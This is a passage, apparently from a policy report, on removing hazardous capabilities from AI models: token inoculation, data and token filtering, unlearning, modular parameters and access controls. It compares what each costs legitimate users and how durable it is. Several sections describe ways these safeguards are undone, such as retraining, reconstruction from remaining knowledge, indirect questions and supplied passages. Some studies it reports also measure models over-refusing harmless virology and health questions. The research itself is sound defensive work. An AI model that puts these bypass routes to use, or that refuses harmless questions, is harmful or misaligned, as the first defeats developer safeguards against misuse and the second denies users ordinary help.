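The model first trains further on biology texts, with the marker placed before each sentence that an automatic score rates as hazardous. It then trains on hazardous questions, learning to give the hazardous answer when the marker comes before the answer and to refuse the same question when the marker is absent. The marker is absent in ordinary use, so the model should refuse. Typing the marker into a question doesn't help users get the hazardous answer, because the model has learned to respond to the marker only at the start of its own answer. In a test, typing it made refusals slightly more common.

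On a model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy on hazardous biology questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong. The average on a set of general and biology questions fell from 79.7% to 74.2%. Training the model to refuse without the marked answers lowered accuracy on the hazardous questions to 1.9%, but it also lowered the average on the other set to 47.9%, mostly because the model started refusing harmless questions.

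The model still did not reliably distinguish hazardous questions from harmless ones. When Lee and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options and had the model write its own answers, it refused 87.9% of the hazardous questions but also 30.1% of ordinary virology questions, none of which the original model had refused. This is better than plain refusal training, after which the model refused 48.2% of the virology questions, but a virologist would still find the model frustrating.

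Token inoculation is closer to blocking a use than to removing a capability. The hazardous knowledge stays in the model, and the training teaches the model to produce it under the right condition. Lee and colleagues assume that users reach the model only through the developer's service. Their threat model excludes anyone who has the weights, since that person can insert the marker wherever they like. The method is therefore an alternative to filters and ordinary refusal training for closed-weight models, but on its own it does not protect an open-weight model.

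Lee and colleagues also argue that keeping the knowledge helps. They varied the share of correct answers among the marked examples from 30% to 100% and trained several models at each level. The models that retained more hazardous knowledge were better at refusing hazardous questions without also refusing harmless ones. The correlation was moderate (0.54 across 24 runs), and all runs used the same base model. If the pattern holds more widely, a developer of a closed-weight model has to choose between the approaches to some extent, because removing a component would also remove knowledge the model needs to recognise the combination.

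## What legitimate users lose

How much legitimate users lose depends mainly on how often the removed component appears alongside other material and how precisely a developer can identify it. Viral proteins rarely appear alongside other material and are usually labeled in databases, and protein models trained without them performed almost as well on other proteins. Children often appear in images with other subjects and are hard to identify precisely, so filtering them out also changed how image models drew playgrounds and mothers.

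A filter's precision *p* is the share of discarded items that belong to the target, so the filter discards (1 − *p*)/*p* harmless items for every harmful one. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues point out in *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) that the classifier for hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance* had a precision of 44% when it caught 98% of its target. At that setting, it discarded about 1.3 harmless documents for each hazardous one and removed over 8% of the training data.

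Shilov and colleagues also measured how removing one subject affects others, using small language models trained on English Wikipedia. They tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter removed only the biology articles, while a strict filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which contain some biology. The strict filter removed more knowledge of biology but did more damage to these neighbouring fields, and even the weak filter made the model somewhat worse at them. Both filtered models did slightly better than an unfiltered one on history, culture and geography, because they spent the same amount of training on fewer subjects. An average score can therefore hide a serious loss for people who work close to the removed field.

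The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that filtering seems to work best on broad domains of knowledge. These domains also have the most legitimate users.

### Filtering words instead of documents

A long, useful document may contain only a few sentences that a developer wants to keep out of the training data. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove only those parts by filtering individual tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model reads. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a proxy they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, a closely related subject.

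The researchers first used the internal signals of an existing language model to label medical tokens in a sample of documents, then trained a small classifier on those labels to sort the whole collection. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or computer security. One version of the filter leaves the medical tokens in the text but doesn't train the model to predict them, while the other replaces them with a blank marker.

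#### What the filtered models kept

Rathi and Radford varied how strict the filters were, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens preserved more ability in biology than filtering whole documents.

They then trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and calculated how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well. At the largest size, the model trained without the medical tokens predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

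The largest filtered models scored at about chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology score, but their scores on other science subjects and on non-science subjects did not noticeably fall. When the models answered common health questions in their own words, another language model rated the answers at least ten times less correct with token filtering than without it. Answers to ordinary requests were about as good as those from unfiltered models.

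The filtered models often gave false medical answers instead of indicating that they lacked the information. One described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. A patient who doesn't know about the filter could be worse off with such a model than with one that refuses to answer.

Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse health questions. The model that never saw medical tokens refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions. The filtered models were also poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily set different rules for different areas of medicine.

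#### Robustness

Token filtering was also harder to undo. Rathi and Radford trained the models further on medical text until they matched an unfiltered model. For comparison, they used RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a model's internal signals towards random noise. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model needed this much medical text to recover, relative to RMU:

| Method | Text needed to recover |
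|---|---|
| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 times as much |
| Token filtering, model still reads the tokens | 3 times as much |
| Token filtering, model never sees the tokens | 13 times as much |

In these experiments, the more precise filter was better for both safety and legitimate users, but this may not always be true. *DETER* (2026), later work on the same medical proxy, actively suppresses medical ability during training. Suppressing individual tokens confined the damage better, but suppressing whole documents made the ability harder to restore. Mistakes in the token labels may explain part of the difference.

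Token filtering looks promising for hazardous knowledge that appears in short, recognisable passages. It is less likely to help with a skill like writing exploits, which a model may learn partly from text that never mentions exploits. Rathi and Radford acknowledge the general problem that some text improves an unwanted ability without containing any of the relevant knowledge.

### Erasing nudity from image models

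An image model can lose more basic abilities along with the removed concept. In *Erasure or Erosion?*, Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026) tested 16 methods for removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They asked the resulting models for harmless scenes, such as a green banana and a brown dog, and measured whether each object had the right colour, shape and position.

They also rewrote 200 prompts that had led to nudity so that, for example, "a naked man" became "a man". This shows whether a method damages harmless pictures closely related to the ones it should prevent. The last two columns below give the change from the original model for some of the methods.

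| Method | Nudity removed | Composition of harmless scenes | Match to rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 93.5% | +1.2% | −1.8% |
| SPM | 59.0% | +0.4% | −2.9% |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.0% | −14.7% |
| ResAlign-u | 100% | −2.8% | −11.4% |
| FMN | 32.0% | −3.5% | −6.6% |
| ESD | 93.0% | −10.5% | −9.2% |
| SalUn | 100% | −48.2% | −74.4% |
| EraseDiff | 100% | −83.7% | −92.7% |

Komaei Koma and colleagues conclude that strong erasure frequently damages composition. In the extreme case, EraseDiff removed all the nudity but left a model that could hardly draw anything on request. They suggest that the model stores many concepts in shared components, so a change aimed at one concept disturbs others.

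Their results also show that the damage is largely avoidable. ResAlign-u removed nudity on every test prompt and lost less than 3% of the composition score. FMN lost slightly more and removed far less nudity.

But some specific losses don't show up in the averages. UCE's score for placing objects correctly relative to each other fell by 21.6%, and ACE's fell by 31.2%. In a second test, UCE was 23.7% less successful at drawing two requested objects together. An illustrator who needs a particular layout would notice these losses even though UCE's overall composition score rose.

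UCE's 93.5% may also overstate how much it removed, because Saha and colleagues found that it often failed when they reworded a request for an erased object. A method that appears to take little away from users may have removed less than the test suggests.

These experiments only tested unlearning nudity, so they don't measure what legitimate users would lose if developers removed a trained model's ability to depict children or filtered sexual content out of the training data.

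### Unlearning cyber knowledge and code

Cybersecurity researchers have mostly measured collateral loss by unlearning offensive cyber knowledge from small open-weight language models. They usually test the models on the cyber part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge on which random guessing scores 25%.

In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that the result of unlearning depends heavily on the texts a developer uses as examples of what to forget. They tested one set of cyber texts that another group had scraped from relevant sources and filtered by length or keywords. When they used it with RMU on Mistral 7B, accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 41.5% to 27.0%, but accuracy on school maths problems fell from 50.2% to 4.5%. With examples chosen by experts, hazardous accuracy fell further, to 24.4%,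 while maths accuracy fell only to 48.2%.

Expert examples did not guarantee a good result, though. With a different unlearning method, they reduced the same model's maths score to 3.7%, while textbook-style examples written by a language model kept it at 47.7%. A developer therefore has to test each combination of examples and method.

Defenders can lose capabilities they need even when a model's general scores hold up. In the run with textbook-style examples, Mistral's general ability fell by less than 2%, but its accuracy on ordinary computer-security questions dropped from 66.0% to 33.7%. RMU with the expert examples left Mistral's accuracy on those questions nearly unchanged at 64.3%, but reduced Llama 3's to 25.0%, no better than guessing.

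Biology showed a similar pattern. RMU with expert examples lowered Mistral's accuracy on college biology from 72.9% to 60.4%, but Llama 3's only from 74.3% to 72.7%. Both language models lost more than the protein models did from training without viruses. The tests are too different to compare directly, but the results are consistent with the idea that leaving material out of training does less damage than removing it afterwards.

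*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) reports better results in cybersecurity. Its method changes how a model represents a hazardous request internally, so that the model handles the request more like a harmless one. On Gemma 2 9B, accuracy on offensive cyber questions fell by 21.2%, while the error on general computing questions was unchanged to one decimal place. The method did about as well on Llama 3.1 8B. RMU also preserved Gemma's performance on general computing questions, but the model's answers to hazardous questions were often nonsense.

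Part of the reason this loss is small may be that the knowledge is still in the model. Easley and Farquhar say their method might only prevent the model from expressing dangerous knowledge, and that it does not stop someone who can retrain the model. Collateral loss is easier to avoid if the method doesn't have to remove anything.

*AGT^AO* (2026) also reports large differences between methods. After cyber unlearning, one existing method reduced a computing score to 15.0, while the college computer science score under the paper's own method was 51.0, compared with 50.0 before unlearning.

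#### Losing the ability to write code

*Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reports more severe losses from trying to make a coding model forget 100 files. Four existing methods achieved about 90% on the paper's measure of forgetting but reduced the model's ability to solve ordinary programming problems by more than 60%. Some of the resulting models refused to write code, while others repeated the same symbols or wrote code with broken syntax.

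The files stood in for copyrighted code, not a dangerous skill, so the experiment does not directly measure what legitimate users would lose if exploit writing were removed. It does suggest that coding ability is easily damaged. A small mistake can stop a program from running, whereas a slightly worse sentence is usually still readable.

Jiang and colleagues' method lowers the probability of the unwanted code and redistributes it among the model's other likely choices. It preserved much more coding ability than existing methods did. They also tested it on code with security flaws and on outdated software functions, and removing longer passages generally caused more damage. But teaching a model not to write insecure code is different from removing its ability to attack other people's code.

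None of these experiments tested whether removing the ability to exploit flaws leaves the ability to find them intact. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unresolved the closely related question of whether data filtering can limit offensive hacking without harming defensive cybersecurity.

### Giving trusted users more access

A developer can reduce what legitimate users lose by restricting a capability only for people it has no reason to trust. Wybitul proposes access controls that depend on the subject of an answer and the verified identity of the user. Experts would sort sensitive subjects into categories, and the developer would decide what proof each category requires. Basic biology might require none, while detailed questions about viral proteins might require an existing biosafety certificate. A system would check each answer as the model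 writes it and stop the answer if the user lacks permission.

The case for verifying users' identity is strongest where the developer would otherwise refuse everyone. An honest user can then accept the refusal, as before, or prove who they are and get the answer. As long as verification keeps out nearly all attackers, it helps legitimate users with little loss of safety.

Access controls burden legitimate users when they cover questions that a model currently answers for anyone. Wybitul estimates that requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of all requests to a general-purpose assistant, but the burden would fall heavily on a few people. A virologist, for example, might need permission for most of a day's work.

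Wybitul estimates that basic identity checks cost less than two dollars per user. Specialist certificates are a bigger obstacle because some countries don't offer them. Linking real names to requests also creates a risk of surveillance or leaks. Wybitul suggests manually approving researchers who cannot get a certificate, and using privacy-preserving methods to keep records. The classifier will still make mistakes, and some harmful knowledge may only be separable into pieces that ordinary users need.

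The proposal is untested, but Anthropic already does something similar by offering Fable to the public and Mythos to vetted organisations. Like filters, these access controls only work for closed-weight models.

### Storing a capability in separate parameters

Training a separate model for each group of users would provide stronger protection than a filter, but it is expensive. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get several versions from one training run by storing a capability in parameters that the developer can later delete. Trusted users would get the complete model, and everyone else would get one without those parameters.

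#### Gradient routing

A model normally learns from a text by making small corrections throughout its parameters. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks some of these corrections, so that what the model learns from chosen text goes mainly into a part set aside for it. The developer deletes that part after training.

The method can work even when the developer fails to label some of the relevant text. Training on the labelled examples stores knowledge of a subject in the special part of the model. The model then uses that part when processing similar, unlabelled text, so more of what it learns from that text is stored there too. When some labels were missing in an experiment with children's stories, the method removed knowledge of stories about forests and trees better than data filtering did.

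The method also made the model worse at other stories, and more so when it redirected more text. A larger experiment used 20 tokens related to virology. Deleting the special part initially increased the model's error by 1.94 on ordinary web text, more than the 1.69 increase on hazardous biology text. Cloud and colleagues had to repair the model by training it briefly on ordinary text. After that and a small amount of retraining on biology, the increases were 0.03 on web text and 0.18 on biology text. The method partly separated the two kinds of knowledge, but deletion also harmed the model's performance on ordinary text.

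#### A smaller loss

Shilov and colleagues developed a version that does less damage. In their Wikipedia experiment, it removed more biology than either the weak or the strict data filter. It reduced performance in medicine, chemistry and the other neighbouring fields less than the strict filter did, though more than the weak one.

General knowledge also declined slightly. The loss was equivalent to wasting about 5% or 6% of the computing used for training, which could be a substantial expense for a large developer.

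The method worked well despite missing labels in an experiment to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories. The researchers left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled, yet after deletion the model was only about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens. But Spanish is much easier to separate from English than dangerous biology is from medicine, and the models in both experiments had at most 254 million parameters.

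#### Several capabilities from one run

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to a shared core for each subject. The four modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The developer can switch each module on or off, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible versions of the model.

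Roland and colleagues give a model a score of 0.95 if it predicts text as well as an unfiltered model that has completed 95% of its training. In a test on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on the special topics it kept and 0.94 on the other stories, while separately filtered models scored 0.96 on both. Users lost slightly more performance with GRAM than with filtering, but GRAM needed only one training run instead of five.

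In models with 800 million parameters trained on real text, GRAM's results were close to data filtering's. When half the labels were missing, GRAM did better, with an average score of 0.60 on the subjects it was supposed to remove, compared with 0.85 for filtering (lower is better). The separation also became stronger as models grew to 5 billion parameters, although the researchers trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

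A developer could also delete a module before releasing an open-weight model and keep the complete version on its own servers. Virologists could still use the complete version through the developer's service, but they could not run it privately on their own computers.

Roland and colleagues concede that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous capability from a useful one when the two overlap substantially. Their cybersecurity module was trained on general cybersecurity research papers, so deleting it would remove both defensive and offensive knowledge. The experiment therefore does not show that a developer could store the ability to write exploits separately from the ability to find flaws. The researchers also measured how well models predict text, not how well they do real tasks, and did not test whether the separation survives the later training that turns a model into an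 assistant.

Separate parameters look most useful for biology, where knowledge of viruses is a fairly distinct subject that few users need. They are less useful for cybersecurity unless someone can separate the two skills during training.

### The three pairs compared

The evidence is strongest for the loss of viral knowledge in protein models and the side effects of removing children from small image models. Nobody seems to have measured what users would lose if developers removed general biology or the ability to find software flaws, probably because the loss would be so large that developers have little reason to try.

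| Choice | What legitimate users lose | Measured or argued? |
|---|---|---|
| **Images:** remove sexual content | Lawful adult uses, some skill at drawing people, and sometimes the ability to compose ordinary scenes | Komaei Koma and colleagues measured the effects of unlearning; evidence on data filtering comes from a developer and its users |
| **Images:** remove children | Pictures of families and schools, and some accuracy in related subjects | Measured side effects in small models; wider cost argued |
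| **Images:** block only the combination | A small part of each component | Measured for objects and painting styles, not for children and sexual content |
| **Biology:** remove knowledge of viruses | Skill in virology, and probably help with vaccines | Maiwald and colleagues measured the loss on viral proteins; effect on vaccine research argued |
| **Biology:** remove general skill | Almost everything the model is for | Argued |
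| **Biology:** block only hazardous uses | Answers to some ordinary virology questions | Measured in one language model |
| **Cybersecurity:** remove exploiting | The ability to confirm flaws, and possibly wider computing skill | Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of unlearning offensive knowledge; cost of removing exploit writing alone argued |
| **Cybersecurity:** remove finding flaws | The ability to check one's own software | Argued |
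| **Cybersecurity:** block exploit requests | Time and access when filters stop defenders and programmers by mistake | Measured for Anthropic's filters |

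## Whether the removed capability comes back

A model can regain a removed capability in two ways. One is relearning, in which someone trains the model further. The other is reconstruction, in which the model uses its remaining knowledge to infer what was removed, without further training.

Relearning matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't monitor how people retrain them. A developer who lets customers retrain a closed-weight model can at least inspect the training data. Reconstruction can happen in either kind of model, because it only requires a user to ask the right question.

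### Hidden or removed

Relearning is much easier if the developer has only hidden a capability. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, tested whether knowledge had been hidden or removed, mainly using Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model. They made it unlearn sets of unrelated facts, such as the years of 20th-century events, then retrained it on some of those facts and tested it on the others. Knowing the year of one event doesn't help in guessing the year of another, so a model that gets the other facts right must have kept them.

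All three unlearning methods Deeb and Roger tried did badly. After retraining, the models' accuracy on facts they hadn't been retaught was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. Even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU strongly enough to ruin the model's other knowledge, its accuracy on the forgotten years was still high after retraining.

The results were better for the birthdays of invented people, which the researchers had taught the model shortly beforehand. With two of the three methods, accuracy after retraining was at most 35%, compared with up to 31% for a model that had never seen the birthdays. Tests that use invented facts may therefore make unlearning look more durable than it is for knowledge from a model's original training, which is the kind that matters for misuse.

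Barez and colleagues explain that most unlearning methods mask a capability and leave the patterns that produce it largely untouched, which makes it easier for further training to restore the capability. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content even when the new training data is harmless and doesn't contain it. A company that adapts an unlearned model to its own documents could therefore restore the capability by accident. *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025) reports that image models also regained some of the erased knowledge after every erasure method tested, though the amount varied.

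### How long filtering holds

If a developer filters the data well enough, the model never learns the capability, so there is nothing hidden to recover. Rathi and Radford, who filtered individual tokens, argue for acting during the original training because a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it.

The best evidence that filtering lasts comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters. They trained some on a full collection of text and others on a version without text related to biological threats. They then trained the models further on the kind of text they had filtered out. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning this material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much further training as the best safeguards added after the original training could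 withstand. According to O'Brien and colleagues, people can consistently undo such safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer.

Filtering also kept working after harmless retraining. Training the filtered models on Wikipedia articles did not raise their scores on questions about biological threats. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's internal signals on hazardous topics. Filtering's durability is an advantage for open-weight models, which many organisations retrain for ordinary purposes.

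O'Brien and colleagues say that 300 million tokens of further training "is not a very large amount" in absolute terms. It is about 0.06% of the 550 billion tokens that the models were first trained on, and each run took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. Anyone who can run a hundred steps can probably run several thousand more at little extra cost. The researchers also accept that a different attempt might succeed where theirs did not.

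O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be the bigger obstacle. WMDP, the set of questions and texts they used, cost over 200,000 US dollars to make, according to its developers. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that collecting good material could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert help. This seems plausible for specialised text that few people can write, but once somebody shares a collection, others can use it for free.

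The argument is also much weaker where the filtered-out material is easy to find. Researchers restored the removed capability in filtered protein models with at most 80 dollars of computing, and most of the relevant protein data is public. Filtered image models also lost their protection with further training. The durability reported in *Deep Ignorance* may therefore depend as much on the subject as on the method.

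### Suppressing a subject during training

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi tried to make relearning harder than filtering alone does. Using the same medical proxy as Rathi and Radford, they discarded the most medical fifth of the training text. At regular intervals during training, they ran one step of training in reverse on some of the discarded documents, which made the model worse at predicting them.

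The measure of relearning was how many tokens of medical research papers each finished model had to train on before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Model size (parameters) | Filtering alone | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression | Suppression compared with filtering alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130,000 | 170,000 | 390,000 | 3 times |
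| 224 million | 120,000 | 170,000 | 470,000 | 4 times |
| 521 million | 120,000 | 160,000 | 1,580,000 | 14 times |
| 1.03 billion | 100,000 | 150,000 | 2,090,000 | 20 times |

Unlearning with RMU after training added little at any model size. Suppression during training added more as the models grew, even though Glarou and Jaggi used a weaker setting for the largest one. Other abilities declined only a little. The largest model became slightly worse at predicting general text, and its error on biology questions rose somewhat more than with filtering alone.

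The twentyfold increase started from a very low base. A token is roughly three quarters of an English word, so the filtered model with a billion parameters caught up after about 75,000 words, the length of one book. The suppressed model needed about 1.6 million words, or some twenty books, which is 0.010% of the text it had originally learned from. If undoing a safeguard costs 10 dollars, a twentyfold increase raises that to 200 dollars, which still stops almost nobody. Glarou and Jaggi make the same point about their budgets, and every method they tested eventually failed by their measure.

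But their measure may exaggerate how much knowledge came back. The largest suppressed model still did worse on medical questions than the model with filtering alone, even after they trained it well past the point where it had caught up on medical papers. A model can probably learn how medical papers are written long before it learns much medicine.

This may partly explain why filtering held for about 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance* but for only 100,000 in *DETER*. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether models could answer questions, while Glarou and Jaggi set their threshold by how well models predicted text. Medicine is also broad and overlaps heavily with biology, so a filtered model probably retains related knowledge that helps it relearn the subject. The two results can't simply be multiplied to predict that suppression would make the larger model resist relearning for six billion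 tokens, because Glarou and Jaggi did not test dangerous knowledge or models above about a billion parameters.

### Reconstruction from what is left

Harmless pieces of knowledge can combine into a harmful capability, and Barez and colleagues argue that this limits what unlearning can achieve. After a developer removes the few hazardous pieces, a capable model may rebuild the capability from the remaining ones, perhaps in a way the developer didn't think to test.

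They expect capabilities to be harder to remove than facts. A developer can trace a fact to particular documents, and general knowledge to a larger set, but can't do this for a capability that arises from several basic skills, because no particular examples produced it. Preventing the model from reconstructing the capability could then require removing a great deal of harmless knowledge, so more durable protection would make the model less useful to legitimate users.

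Barez and colleagues argue this but ran no experiment to support it. Other researchers have tested simpler versions of the claim, nearly always by removing facts.

#### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

If a developer filters every statement of a dangerous fact out of the training data, hints about it may remain in other documents, and a model might put them together. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested this by training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on the distances between an unknown place called "City 50337" and known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. No document named the place. After training, the model could say that the city was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without seeing any of the distances again.

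Models also worked out the rule behind a set of numbers, and inferred from individual flips whether a coin was biased. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks where the two were compared. However, the models were unreliable when the hidden structure was complicated.

This shows that a model can still learn a fact that was filtered out of its training data, but not how often this happens in practice. The model was trained on about 5,000 examples for each unknown place, all of them about its location, whereas hints about a real dangerous fact would be rarer and mixed in with other training data. But both models are now very old, and newer ones are presumably better at this kind of inference.

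#### Removing the facts that imply a fact

An unlearned fact can also follow from other facts in the model. For example, a model that no longer stores the fact that two people are siblings may still store the names of their parents. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) defines a stricter goal, under which a fact is deeply unlearned only if it is neither among the model's remaining facts nor deducible from them by a given set of logical rules.

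They invented a family of 100 people, with 400 facts about who is related to whom and 300 about their lives, and taught these to four language models. They then tried to deeply unlearn one family relationship at a time, which could mean removing more than ten facts. On average, none of the four methods removed at least 80% of the necessary facts while keeping at least 80% of the others. Losing a fifth of the other facts is a lot of damage for forgetting one. The larger models did somewhat better, but the largest had only eight billion parameters. The facts were also invented, and Deeb and Roger found invented facts easier to remove than knowledge from a model's original training.

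Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, tested larger models on facts about *Harry Potter* characters that the models had already learned. For each of 100 target facts, they looked for routes by which the model could infer it. A route works only if the model has every fact along it, so they defined a route's strength as the model's lowest confidence in any fact along it, *C*(*P*) = min *u*(*t*), where *u*(*t*) is the confidence in fact *t* on route *P*.

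They compared removing only the target, removing all the supporting facts they had found, and removing the minimum cut, which is the smallest set of facts that breaks every route. The table gives the results for Gemma 4 31B with one unlearning method, which runs ordinary training in reverse.

| What the researchers removed | How far the routes were weakened (0 to 1) | Nearby facts answered as before | Score on reasoning problems |
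|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 100% | 81% |
| Target facts only | 0.55 | 89% | 74% |
| Targets and all supporting facts | 1.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Targets and the minimum cut | 0.69 | 91% | 70% |

Removing all the supporting facts closed every route but destroyed the model. The minimum cut did little harm but left many routes partly open. Removing all the supporting facts did much less damage to the other model, Qwen3.5 27B. The removal scored 0.96, and the model still answered 71% of nearby facts as before. The minimum cut became less effective on Qwen as the list of facts to forget grew, with the average score falling from 0.99 for 50 targets to 0.73 for 200.

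Wang and colleagues measured whether the supporting facts survived, not whether the model used them to work out the target. A model may have all the facts it needs and still fail to combine them, so their results are better evidence of what is lost by preventing reconstruction than of how often reconstruction happens.

#### Asking indirectly

Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, came closer to testing what users would see. They asked unlearned models direct questions about the removed facts and six kinds of indirect question whose answers depend on those facts. For example, a model that no longer gives an actor's nationality may still give the continent his country is in. They measured forgetting as 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before).

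With one method, Llama 3.1 8B showed 72% forgetting by this measure on direct questions, but only 27% on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false conclusion. But with a different method on the same model, four of the six kinds of indirect question showed more forgetting than the direct ones. A developer who tests only with direct questions can therefore get a badly misleading result.

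A model that answers the indirect question correctly may have reconstructed the actor's nationality from other facts, or it may still contain the nationality in a form that the direct question no longer brings out. If the fact was only hidden, the model needs better unlearning, but if it was reconstructed, other facts have to be removed. Qian and colleagues did not distinguish between the two explanations.

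#### From facts to skills

None of these experiments tested whether a model can rebuild a dangerous skill. Deeb and Roger say their test wouldn't work for a skill such as coding, because skills are hard to divide into parts that reveal nothing about each other.

The closest evidence comes from models never trained for the skill. Anthropic avoided cyber training for Opus 5, but the model became much better at writing exploits than its predecessor as its general ability improved. Protein models trained without viral proteins could still make some useful predictions about them. Both cases fit the claim that general ability can partly replace a missing component, though neither involved a model losing a skill and then regaining it.

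#### Supplying the missing knowledge

A user can also give the model the information it lacks, so the model doesn't have to relearn or reconstruct it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats and tested their models with and without a passage that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the passage. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model largely prevented it from using the passage to answer, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and a supplied passage.

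The researchers point out that a person who can find the passage could simply read it, so the model may not help much. This argument is convincing for a single fact, but less so if the model's general skill lets a user do something with the passage that they could not do alone. Developers of biology models deliberately keep that skill. For a closed-weight model, the same weakness can be useful, because a developer could filter hazardous knowledge out of the model and give only trusted users access to a database that contains it.

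### Does removing a component last longer than blocking a combination?

None of the studies cited here directly compares removing a component with blocking a combination, so which lasts longer remains an open question. The main reason to expect removing a component to last longer is that the model has more to relearn. A model that never learned to draw cats has to learn what they look like, whereas one that is only blocked from drawing cat sketches can already draw both cats and sketches. Rewording a prompt may also get around a blocked combination, and Nie and colleagues did not test whether relearning undoes CoGFD.

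The existing evidence can't confirm that removing a component lasts longer than blocking a combination, because developers did the two at different stages. The lasting removals came from filtering a subject out of the data before training, while the attempts to block a combination changed a finished model. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that a component would also come back quickly if the developer unlearned it after training. A fair comparison would use the same method on two copies of a model, removing a harmless component from one and blocking a harmless combination in the other, and then measure how much work it takes to undo each change.

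A removed component may be easy to restore because it has legitimate uses, so examples to retrain on tend to be common. O'Brien and colleagues' hope that scarce data will hold people back applies best to narrow, specialised knowledge. Examples of a harmful combination are often rarer, and in the case of child sexual abuse material they are illegal to possess. But these barriers help a developer who blocks the combination only if restoring it requires such examples, and the findings on harmless retraining suggest that it may not.

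The answer probably also differs between fields. Where the two components overlap, as in biology and cybersecurity, the remaining one can partly make up for the removed one, especially as models become more capable. Developers of closed-weight models can test each new version and add filters when a capability returns. Developers of open-weight models have to get the removal right before release, so the lack of a direct comparison matters most for them.

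## How each choice can be verified

A developer who says a model is safe from a particular misuse may mean that they filtered the training data, that the model lacks one of the component capabilities, or that the model cannot produce the harmful combination. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and different people can check each one.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
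| The developer filtered the data | The filtering rule, its error rate on a hand-labelled sample, and proof that the model learned only from the filtered data | The developer, or an auditor with access to the data |
| The model lacks the component | Varied requests, attempts at relearning, and comparison with an unfiltered copy | Any user can try requests; retraining tests need the weights or the developer's help |
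| The model cannot produce the combination | Determined attempts to produce it | Security testers on their own systems; for child sexual abuse material, only people whom the law protects |

Proving that training data was filtered doesn't always prove that the model lacks the capability. Stable Diffusion 2.x, for example, could still produce sexual images after filtering. Proving that a capability is missing doesn't always prove that the harm is prevented either, because in biology and cybersecurity general skill can partly replace a missing component.

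### Checking the data

A developer who claims to have filtered its data should be able to say how much the filter missed. Nobody can look through millions of images, so the developer has to estimate this from a hand-labelled sample. Creţu and colleagues used such a sample to estimate that their filter missed about 9,800 images of children in CC3M. They multiplied the size of the collection (2,267,817 images) by the share that contain people (41.9%), the share of those that show a child (16.9%) and the share of the child images that the filter missed (6.1%).

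The accuracy of the estimate depends on the labelled sample. One group of researchers found that two commercial tools detected at most 75.3% of images of children, while another reported 99.0% for a different kind of detector. Creţu and colleagues, whose own best result was 94%, point out that the 99.0% came from an easier test, which did not count drawings of children and included only those images of children whose captions contained certain words. Their own test had a possible flaw, because part of their detector had been trained on 1,983 of the 10,000 test images. Leaving those images out changed the detection rates by no more than two or three percentage points.

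An outsider can rarely repeat such a check. It requires the training data, which most companies keep private, and proof that the company trained the model on the filtered version. Even Thorn did not audit what companies told it about their filtering.

The claim can also be true of only part of a model, because a reused component, such as the one that processes requests, may have been trained on unfiltered data.

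A US bill would reward this kind of evidence. It would give legal protection to companies that follow new guidelines for screening training data in good faith, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse*. Senator Cornyn's office argues that many companies do not screen their data for harmful material because the collections are so large. The bill tracker Legilist lists no action after the bill's referral to a Senate committee in July 2025. The bill is about abuse material in training data, so a company could follow the guidelines and still have a model that combines children with sexual content.

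### Counting attempts

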